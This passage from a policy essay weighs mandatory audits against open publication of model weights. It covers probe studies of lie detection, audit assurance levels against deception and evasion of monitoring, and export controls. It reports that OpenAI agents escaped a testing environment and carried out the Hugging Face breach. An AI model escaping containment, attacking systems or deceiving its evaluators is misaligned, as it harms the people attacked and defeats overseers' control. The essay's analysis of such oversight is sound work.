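Tse and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safeguards. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records could remove protections without knowing it. Flaws in a base model also carry over into every product built on it, and the developer's fix reaches only the users who install it. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to tell who introduced a fault.

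Auditing every derivative would be unworkable because there are thousands of them, and most change nothing that matters for safety. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers re-test the affected parts of a model after a material change to its training data, training methods, tools or form of release. If the same rule applied to derivatives, a business that taught a model its house style would not have to re-test it, but a company that gave one extensive new training in virology would. Tse and colleagues also give some of the work to the platforms that host models, which can at least see the altered versions that people post publicly. Hidden markers in the weights might help trace a derivative to its source, but they are hard to preserve once others can edit the model.

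None of these rules will bind a person who strips the safeguards from a model and posts it anonymously. In that case, the law can act only on the developer before the original model is published, and on whoever hosts the altered copy afterwards.

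## Do public weights make a mandatory audit unnecessary?

One argument for openness is that the public will examine the original model better than an appointed auditor would. Anyone can download the weights and test them without asking the developer. Many independent examiners should find more faults than one team under contract, and they can check each other's results. If so, legally requiring an audit adds little to what publication already provides. The companies' July 2026 letter comes close to this argument by listing evaluation and red teaming among the benefits of openness, but it does not call audits unnecessary.

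Public weights make a mandatory audit unnecessary only if outsiders can use them to find what an auditor would look for, and if enough people look early enough for their findings to matter.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

A researcher who tests a closed model through its public service depends on the company. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) note in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that such researchers often cannot tell which version they are testing or whether it matches the one customers use. The company may also monitor their tests and can withdraw their access.

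*Silent Updates* (2026) reports that seven of nine AI providers published quantitative safety results, but that no public mechanism tied those results to the model in use. Published weights largely solve this problem because anyone can compute a hash of the file (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes) and confirm that they have the version someone else tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that evaluators of open models can benefit from repeatable attack tests and community review.

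*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) goes further, concluding that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or tries to explain how they work. This is good evidence for openness over ordinary public access to a closed model, but weaker evidence against audits, because an auditor with a legal right to see a closed model's internals would have access that an academic with a public account lacks.

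### How much does deeper access help?

Researchers disagree about how much access to a model an auditor needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite one paper that treats black-box access as a necessary minimum and another that calls it insufficient for a rigorous audit. They also cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary access did not. Open-weight releases normally provide less than the successful team had, since most developers keep their training data private.

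Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits to compare the value of access with that of an auditor's other resources. The auditor in each was a probe, a small neural network trained for the job. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how much data it had and how large it was, which is what they mean by computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. At the next level it received the numerical scores behind the answer, and at higher levels the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with those nearest the output.

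The fairness audit used 1,650 small classifiers that sort inputs into two categories. The probe estimated how far each classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people, using between 4 and 100 queries. This gap can range from 0 to 1. Except with the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because an auditor can measure the gap from the model's outputs alone.

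The manipulation audit, on another 1,500 small classifiers, tested whether the auditor could catch a dishonest developer. The developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer while looking plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it would rank a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the answer scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, adding the model's numerical score raised the probe's result by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data brought little improvement.

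Publishing the weights is better than any of these levels of access because it rules out the trick. An auditor who runs the model on her own machine gets its real answers. The developer could still publish one model and use a different one in its own products, but the auditor would at least know which model she had tested.

The lie-detection audit used four open-weight language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received instructions, hidden from the probe, either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe had to identify the lies. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90 on average. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Full access added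 0.21 for Mistral's model but 0.08 for Google's, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Even with full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the lie was to choose a different answer from the one the model gave under neutral conditions, the probes did no better than guessing on Meta's and Mistral's models. More access or more data sometimes made the results worse, plausibly because the probe fit the lies in its training data too closely.

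These results suggest that full access to a model is not always enough to audit it well. Access was decisive for catching a dishonest developer, but it hardly helped in measuring fairness, and it did not produce a lie-detection method that worked on unfamiliar lies. Someone who downloads a model gets the access but not the examples, the computing power or the method.

But the study provides only limited evidence about frontier models. Two of the audits used very small classifiers, and the third tested larger models on a single question using benchmark data. Goyal and colleagues also did not test what an auditor gains from access to the weights or training data. They probed models without changing them, whereas a worst-case test involves retraining the model, which requires the weights or the developer's help. Supporters of openness can fairly reply that the study leaves out one of the main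 benefits of having the weights.

### How often do outsiders look?

Outside evaluators have inspected prominent open-weight models, although public weights alone don't show that anyone has. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated at least five open-weight models, all Chinese. In 2025, it compared DeepSeek V3.1 with American models and, in November, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the month it came out. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and measured Kimi K3's hacking ability in July. CAISI (2026) found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Irregular, a private security firm, also tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, according to its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

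This is a respectable record, and it came about without an audit mandate. But the examiners were government staff and specialists rather than the large crowd the argument relies on.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a wider count that covers both open and closed models. The researchers collected 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 sources that appeared afterwards, 211 of them written entirely by outsiders. On a scale of detail from 0 to 3, the developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, since the researchers searched for outside papers about each subject, while a developer's report scored zero on any subject it ignored. Even so, outsiders clearly do a lot of the evaluation.

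Outsiders concentrated on popular models, however, and gave whole categories of models little scrutiny. That is a smaller problem for frontier models, which tend to be well known. More importantly, Reuel and colleagues counted evaluations of social effects, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Their figures don't show how many outsiders test whether models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the focus of most proposals for frontier audits.

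There may also be few people who can examine a frontier model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Park 2026, *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*), so running it privately takes far more than a home computer. Researchers can pay a hosting company instead, which *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* notes is often cheap. Retraining a model of that size to see how dangerous it could become costs much more.

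### Inspection after an irreversible release

CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.AI released the weights. It published the assessment nine days later, by which time the model had been available to download for a month. CAISI found that the model's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison.

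The usual argument for public inspection comes from open-source software, where someone finds a bug, the maintainers fix it and users install the new version. But someone misusing a model has no reason to install a safer one, so finding a flaw after release does much less to limit the harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that, as open models get better at hacking, the danger of misuse is lasting and cannot be undone, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

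Late findings can still help defenders and inform decisions about the next model. Outsiders can sometimes test a model before its weights are released. Park reports that British and American government testers published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They found that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations. Four days left little time to act, and neither government had an obvious way to make a Chinese company wait. An American or British audit mandate might have faced the same difficulty.

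Some open developers arrange outside testing in advance. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a fully open family of models whose makers carry out a manual safety evaluation that can block a release. They also give independent testers early access, including to versions with the refusals removed. This team shares far more than weights, yet it evidently doesn't treat publication as a substitute for outside testing beforehand. In the framework that Z.AI helped to produce, Tse and colleagues also call for a third-party audit when an open release exceeds the closed frontier, and for lighter checks on models well below it. Open models still trail the best closed ones, so few releases would need that audit today.

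### Safety claims without the training data

Tan and colleagues support open-source AI, but they don't think weights alone make a model auditable. They argue that without the training data and the details of later training, outsiders cannot verify a developer's safety claims or fully understand why a model behaves as it does. They overstate the problem when they say outsiders can then only observe outputs, because anyone with the weights can also examine the model's internal activity. But their main point is sound. If a developer says it removed virology papers from the training data, an outsider can test how well the model answers questions about viruses, but can't check what the filter removed or how the developer decided what to remove.

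Developers' documentation often does little to fill this gap. Casper and colleagues examined ten of the most downloaded open models of 2025 and found that six came with at least a brief account of how the developer had selected the data, in some cases three sentences or fewer. Developers generally did not report testing how well their models resisted tampering.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, the description a developer publishes alongside a model, and 75.2 per cent of the models had sections on safety. Many of these sections gave only general warnings, without saying how the model was tested or when its safeguards failed, so readers could not reproduce the claims. The researchers also counted safety-related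 terms in each card and found no meaningful link with the number of downloads. Counting terms is a crude measure, but the result is some evidence against the many-examiners argument. If having many users pushed developers to explain themselves, the more popular models should have had fuller documentation.

Publishing the training data too would answer much of this objection, but even the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires only a detailed description of the data. Some developers will withhold the data for copyright, privacy or competitive reasons. They could still show it to an auditor who must keep it confidential.

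### Auditing the company

An audit can also cover a company's security and decisions, which nobody can read from a file of weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should mainly assess the company as a whole, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about its developer. The company may be using a riskier model internally, or its staff may not follow its written procedures. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such company-wide audits, and some co-authors work for groups that evaluate models, so they have an interest in the idea.

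Four proposed AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Length | Main access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions, with some safeguards switched off; some company documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled testing; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
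| 2: moderate | Months | Some model internals; training and testing logs; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
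| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; short-notice physical inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the lowest level could be achieved immediately. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

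Anyone who downloads an open-weight model immediately has the kind of access to it that an auditor of a closed company would get at level 3. But they don't get the company documents that come with level 1, and they can't examine models the developer hasn't released.

Brundage and colleagues wrote the framework for closed models and say that only part of it applies to open ones. Auditors have no reason, for example, to check whether weights that anyone can download are secure against theft. But an open-weight developer may still have unreleased models to protect, and it has to decide whether its test results justify publishing a model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) give the example of Meta, which published its most advanced models of the time without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Outsiders can't tell from the weights whether Meta followed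 its own rules.

Some advocates of openness accept part of this point. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Mark Surman describes a framework he co-wrote in which openness is a matter of degree and each published component affects who can inspect a system. According to the framework, nobody can assess safety from the model alone, because the safeguards around it and the way an organisation governs it also matter. This view is hard to reconcile with the idea that publishing the weights can fully replace an audit.

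### The inquiry at OpenAI

Openness looks strongest when compared with an outside investigation that depended on a company's permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped a testing environment hacked Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only external investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from their report. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law defines a critical safety incident too narrowly.

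METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the investigators' own, more favourable account. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and the company invited them back twice to study more data. It gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. The investigators could not query the main model, but OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text pointed out, and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

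The investigation still had substantial limits. OpenAI had added one of the seven questions, on whether the test itself contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

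Published weights would have removed some of these limits, because anyone could have run the model and asked their own questions. But about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a company that publishes some of its models can also keep others internal. The investigators also worked mainly from the agents' messages and transcripts, which OpenAI held. Someone with only the weights could have tried to reproduce the behaviour but could not have established what the agents did that week.

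OpenAI could set the terms because it had no legal duty to give these investigators access. The case therefore supports a right of access for auditors at least as well as it supports open weights. A law could let investigators choose their own questions and publish without the company's consent, but someone would then have to decide who qualifies as an investigator.

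## Do mandates hand power to large companies and officials?

Under any audit mandate, someone must choose the auditors, set the test and decide what happens after a bad result. Critics object on economic grounds that audits have fixed costs, which burden small developers most and so protect the large companies that sell closed models. They also object on political grounds that an official who sets the test and picks the approved users can reward friends and punish enemies. These objections are separate, though people often combine them. Exempting small developers would answer much of the economic objection but not the political one.

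### What an audit would cost

The published estimates of compliance costs are poor. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that bringing some AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, and that the Act could add up to 17 per cent to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) also gives a 17 per cent figure, taken from a 2021 study published three years before the EU adopted the Act. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that AI laws could cost the American economy billions of dollars but calls such estimates notoriously unreliable. As an alternative, its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed.

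The objection also depends on compliance costing roughly the same amount however small the developer is, which a percentage does not show. If compliance always cost 17 per cent, small and large developers would bear the same proportional burden.

An outside audit may well have a cost like that. The table compares two assumed audit bills, $500,000 and $1 million, with the cost of four training runs. The bills are in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimates for their two lightest audits, but those estimates were made with frontier companies in mind, so a small developer with a single model might pay less. The figures for the GPT models come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which uses data from the research group Epoch AI, and the last figure comes from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

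| Training run | Estimated cost | Assumed $500,000 audit, as a share | Assumed $1 million audit, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $50,000 | 1,000% | 2,000% |
| GPT-3 | $2.1 million | 24% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | $41 million | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| A model trained with 10^26 operations | About $100 million | 0.5% | 1% |

For a developer with GPT-3's budget, the cheaper audit would add about a quarter to the training bill. For one at California's threshold of 10^26 operations, it would add half a per cent. So the premise about fixed costs is right. The table's shares are somewhat too high for every developer, because developers also pay for salaries and failed experiments. But the table also leaves out lawyers, staff time and delays while waiting for a result, which may matter more to a start-up than the auditor's fee.

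### Who would have to pay

The main American laws would not apply to a developer with the budget of GPT-2 or GPT-3. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53's compute and revenue tests subject five to eight companies, including Meta and Microsoft, to its heavier duties. The estimate is rough, since Brookings also says that no current model reaches the compute threshold.

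California and New York do not require outside audits, but Illinois now does. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the state's new Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires independent third parties to audit large frontier developers. The audits are meant to check that a company's safety procedures work as intended, rather than relying on the company's own account. The requirement does not cover small developers, the group critics say mandatory audits will crush.

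A start-up could still fall under such rules by modifying someone else's model. Brundage and colleagues count a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends an existing model's abilities, for instance by training it further. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* considers a cut-off at 15 per cent of the computing power used to train the original. For a model at California's threshold, that much fine-tuning would cost over $15 million, which probably only large organisations could afford.

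Many frontier open-weight developers are also large companies. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026, making them the world's most widely adopted family of open models. Meta and OpenAI have published weights too. A $500,000 audit would not keep any of these companies out of the market.

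The hard cases are companies that have raised enough money to train a model near the frontier but don't yet earn much. California's revenue test exempts them from the heavier duties, but it would also miss a dangerous model from a company with few sales. A test based on what the model can do would cover that model, but a small company would then have to pay for the audit. Governments could pay for the audits, which would remove the direct cost but not the delay.

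Anthropic's proposal combines a capability threshold with an exemption for smaller developers. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls this the right structure but says that AI labs should not set the thresholds alone. That seems sensible, because a small change in a threshold could subject a lab's rival to the rules. Critics can also fairly object that a legislature that starts by regulating only the largest developers may later lower the threshold.

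### Companies that build on open models

In the letter they signed in July 2026, Microsoft and others argue more broadly that published models increase competition. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on these models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task, which the signatories say creates rivalry among cloud services, chipmakers and applications as well as model developers. If an audit led Meta to delay or abandon a release, thousands of smaller organisations that had not been audited themselves could lose out.

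An exemption for small developers does not answer this argument. But its strength depends on whether audits would deter large companies from publishing weights, and there is little evidence that they would. Thinking Machines and Z.AI both arranged outside testing and then published their weights. A long delay, or a law that let officials block a release, would deter companies more than the audit fee.

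Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that open-weight models do less for democratisation, innovation and accountability than their supporters claim. Publishing weights lets many more people use and adapt a model, but it gives them little say over which models a few wealthy companies decide to train.

Both sides have money at stake. IBM, Dell and Nvidia have direct commercial reasons to want open models to flourish, according to AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI*. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the July letter in his first post on X. On the other side, Mishcon de Reya notes that a well-funded laboratory can comply with Anthropic's proposed rules more easily than a small open-source team can.

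Critics call that proposal regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves at the public's expense. A company could support mandatory tests because rivals can't afford them, or because it believes its own warnings about AI. The details of a proposal are better evidence of capture than guesses about motive. Rules that exempt small rivals would do little to protect Anthropic from them, so it is more plausible that the proposal would protect Anthropic from mid-sized and Chinese competitors.

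### The secret test and the chosen partners

The political argument is strongest where officials have discretion and outsiders cannot see how they use it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* bases this argument on the June 2026 executive order. The order keeps the process for designating covered models classified. It also does not define the "trusted partners" who receive early access, specify how long that access lasts, or set a deadline for giving everyone else access. A developer and the government could therefore restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

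The order also has officials design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. Large companies might prefer this to ordinary regulation, since they can expect to influence the officials who decide. Just Security reports that within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach agencies "proactively" and position themselves for trusted-partner status. A small open-source team is less likely to have lawyers who can do that.

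*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a milder reading. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. But CSIS also found signs of political influence. The order gives the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a role in designating covered models. The administration had postponed an earlier version after tech executives objected, and the final order cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

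CSIS was right that the text is voluntary, but the government's later conduct has made the milder reading harder to accept. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives two hypothetical examples of what officials could do in secret. They could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

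Outsiders would struggle to find out if one did. In October, Conner's list of open questions still included who had access to the unpublished framework and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials have a reasonable motive for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train a model to pass a published test, but that hardly justifies hiding the rules for choosing partners.

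### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

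Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and officials may have had evidence it had not seen. The company had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, but this cooperation did not prevent the directive.

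On 26 June, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos, and Anthropic said it could supply the model to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce withdrew the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. This gives other companies little guidance on how to avoid similar controls.

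The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person regardless of country. In three advisory opinions published between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had also treated remote access to software as something other than an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar point about the models, since users receive answers to their prompts but never see the weights, architecture or source code.

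Some people suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic. In February, the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military uses of its models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, calls that label unconstitutional retaliation, and a court temporarily blocked it. Nobody has shown that the June letter had the same motive. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But Commerce did not publish its reasons, which left the suspicion unanswered.

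The episode is good evidence that officials can abruptly take a product off the market without disclosing their reasons. It is much weaker evidence against mandatory audits, because Commerce used an export power that would exist with or without an audit law, and no failed audit triggered the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that Commerce may be limited to one-off private directives unless the government considers broader safety rules. On this view, the lack of a proper mandate made the arbitrary decision more likely.

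### Could officials do the same to an open model?

The order was effective because Fable and Mythos were closed and Anthropic controlled all access to them. A business that depended on Fable lost it overnight, while one running an open model on its own machines could have kept using it. This is an advantage of open weights, but it exists because released weights can't be recalled, which is also why other people want testing before release.

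American export rules have also restricted open models less than closed ones. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that section 734.7 of the regulations excludes widely disseminated software, broadly in line with First Amendment values. inno3, a French open-source consultancy, calls this exclusion a structural protection for models that are complete, freely accessible and available without prior approval. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models only. The Trump administration later dropped the rule. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a practical reason for leaving open models alone: nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

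This protection probably begins only when the developer publishes the weights. Until then they are private, and Commerce could send the developer a letter just before release. Its case might be stronger than it was against Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology, but that letting them send prompts probably doesn't. A developer that first shared its weights with a few approved partners might also fall outside the exclusion, since the weights would not yet be freely available. So the June order does suggest a risk to open-weight developers in the period before publication.

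### Is publishing weights protected speech?

An American developer that received such a letter could argue that publishing weights is speech. If courts agreed, a rule requiring official approval before publication would be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs. EFF fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish the idea that "code is speech". In June 2026, it argued that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns. EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may ultimately justify limited regulation.

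The early cases mostly concern source code, the text that programmers write and read. In *Bernstein* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found encryption source code expressive because cryptographers used it to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding. The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger* (2000) and held that the First Amendment protects source code generally. In *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit extended some protection to object code, the version that computers run, when programmers use it to communicate. The court still upheld a ban on posting software that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the software did.

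A newer decision about computer files for 3D-printing guns, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), makes this argument harder to make. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming its protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Judges must consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The publishers lost because their complaint did not explain what the files contained or expressed, so the court did not decide whether files of this kind are speech.

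The publishers have asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict between the Third Circuit's approach and *Junger*. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes it as a dispute over when the function of code matters. Under *Junger*, a court first accepts that the code is speech, then considers its function when deciding whether the government may restrict it. The Third Circuit's approach allows the code's function to defeat the speech claim at the start. Developers of open-weight models would much prefer the *Junger* rule, because no one disputes that weights have a function.

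Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are far less expressive than source code. They are billions of numbers that even an expert can't understand by reading, and people mainly use them to make a computer run a model. Rozenshtein argues that being able to learn about a model from its weights isn't enough to create a general right to distribute them, and cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's observation that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery.

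Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A ban that prevented people from using AI models at all might violate their rights, much as a ban on selling a video game would. Someone might also publish weights as a protest against regulation. The government could still restrict that protest if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and went no further than necessary.

This argument is persuasive about companies releasing commercial products, but less so about researchers. Scientists do learn from weights by running them, altering them and examining the model's internal activity. Under the Third Circuit's test, a university that published weights for other scientists to study would probably have a better claim than a company shipping a coding assistant. The university could still lose, as the defendant in *Corley* did.

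Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. Even if it does apply, they expect courts to allow a system of official approval for model releases, because such a system can include procedural safeguards for developers. Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models, so opponents may want to check this legal analysis against another source. But those opponents should be reassured that, according to Mark and Scher, Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could run such a system.

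These authorities mostly concern bans and licences. Requiring developers to test a model but leaving them free to publish it afterwards would restrict much less and should be easier to defend, though it would still carry legal risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and describe California as an early test case. A mandate to publish audit results could face a similar challenge.

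TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that the government could dictate what models say if their outputs were not protected expression. The Center for American Progress similarly fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content in return for allowing its release. A law that limited testing to named dangers, such as hacking or biological weapons, would give officials less opportunity to do this than one that required a test of whether a model was "safe".

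### Limiting officials' discretion

Several critics of the current American system want a better law rather than no law. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These limits would also apply to action against open-weight models. Despite its experience in June, Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

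Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking ability is a good subject for a binding rule because the test is relatively objective, since a model either exploits an existing vulnerability or it doesn't. That is true of one vulnerability, but someone still has to decide how many exploits, of what difficulty and with what tools, make a model dangerous, and favouritism could influence that decision. A statute could require officials to publish the threshold and explain each decision, while keeping the test questions secret.

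Congress already has examples to work from, such as *The Frontier Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026. The bill defines "deploy" as including making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. This appears to cover publishing weights. Open-weight advocates can read that definition and lobby to change it, which they cannot do with an unpublished framework.

A right of appeal would help, but its value depends on how quickly appeals are decided. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the June order. It filed on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later, 18 days after issuing it. If an open-weight developer had to wait months for a ruling, its model might be out of date before it could publish. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary agency procedures may be too slow for AI. A law could reduce the problem by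 letting developers publish after a short deadline unless officials have given reasons to stop them.

Using independent auditors, as Illinois does, would take the testing itself away from officials. Someone would still have to decide who is qualified, and an auditor that relied on a developer for fees might hesitate to criticise it. Public rules for accrediting auditors and limits on how developers choose them would reduce both problems. These measures would not have protected Anthropic in June, since Commerce could have sent the same letter after a favourable audit.

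### Is an exemption for open weights a favour?

The August framework reportedly exempts developers of open models from a government test, but this does not remove the risk of political favouritism. If people have reason to suspect that the framework favours large closed companies because it is unpublished, they also have reason to suspect that it favours Nvidia, Meta and the other companies that campaigned for open weights less than two weeks before the briefing. The timing does not prove that their campaign won the exemption.

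If officials can withdraw an exemption in private, a company that depends on it also has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The exemption therefore gives officials some of the same power that a licence would.

Mishcon de Reya argues that rules based on a model's capabilities are easier to justify in law than rules based on whether its weights are open. A capability-based rule would apply equally to an open model from Alibaba and a closed one from Anthropic if they could do the same damage, and would not apply to weaker models. The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to this, since its exemption for open-source models does not cover those that pose systemic risk.

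## Do limits on access work, and whom do they hurt?

Advocates of open weights say that limits on access mainly keep capable models away from defenders, because attackers ignore rules that security teams have to follow. If so, a rule could do harm even if it treated open and closed models alike. The advocates also say that one country's limits achieve little when anyone can download a comparable model from another country.

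### The Hugging Face breach

Open-weight advocates most often cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software to run the attacker's code on one of its machines. The attacker then collected credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters over a weekend. AI agents carried out the whole attack in many thousands of actions. They reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

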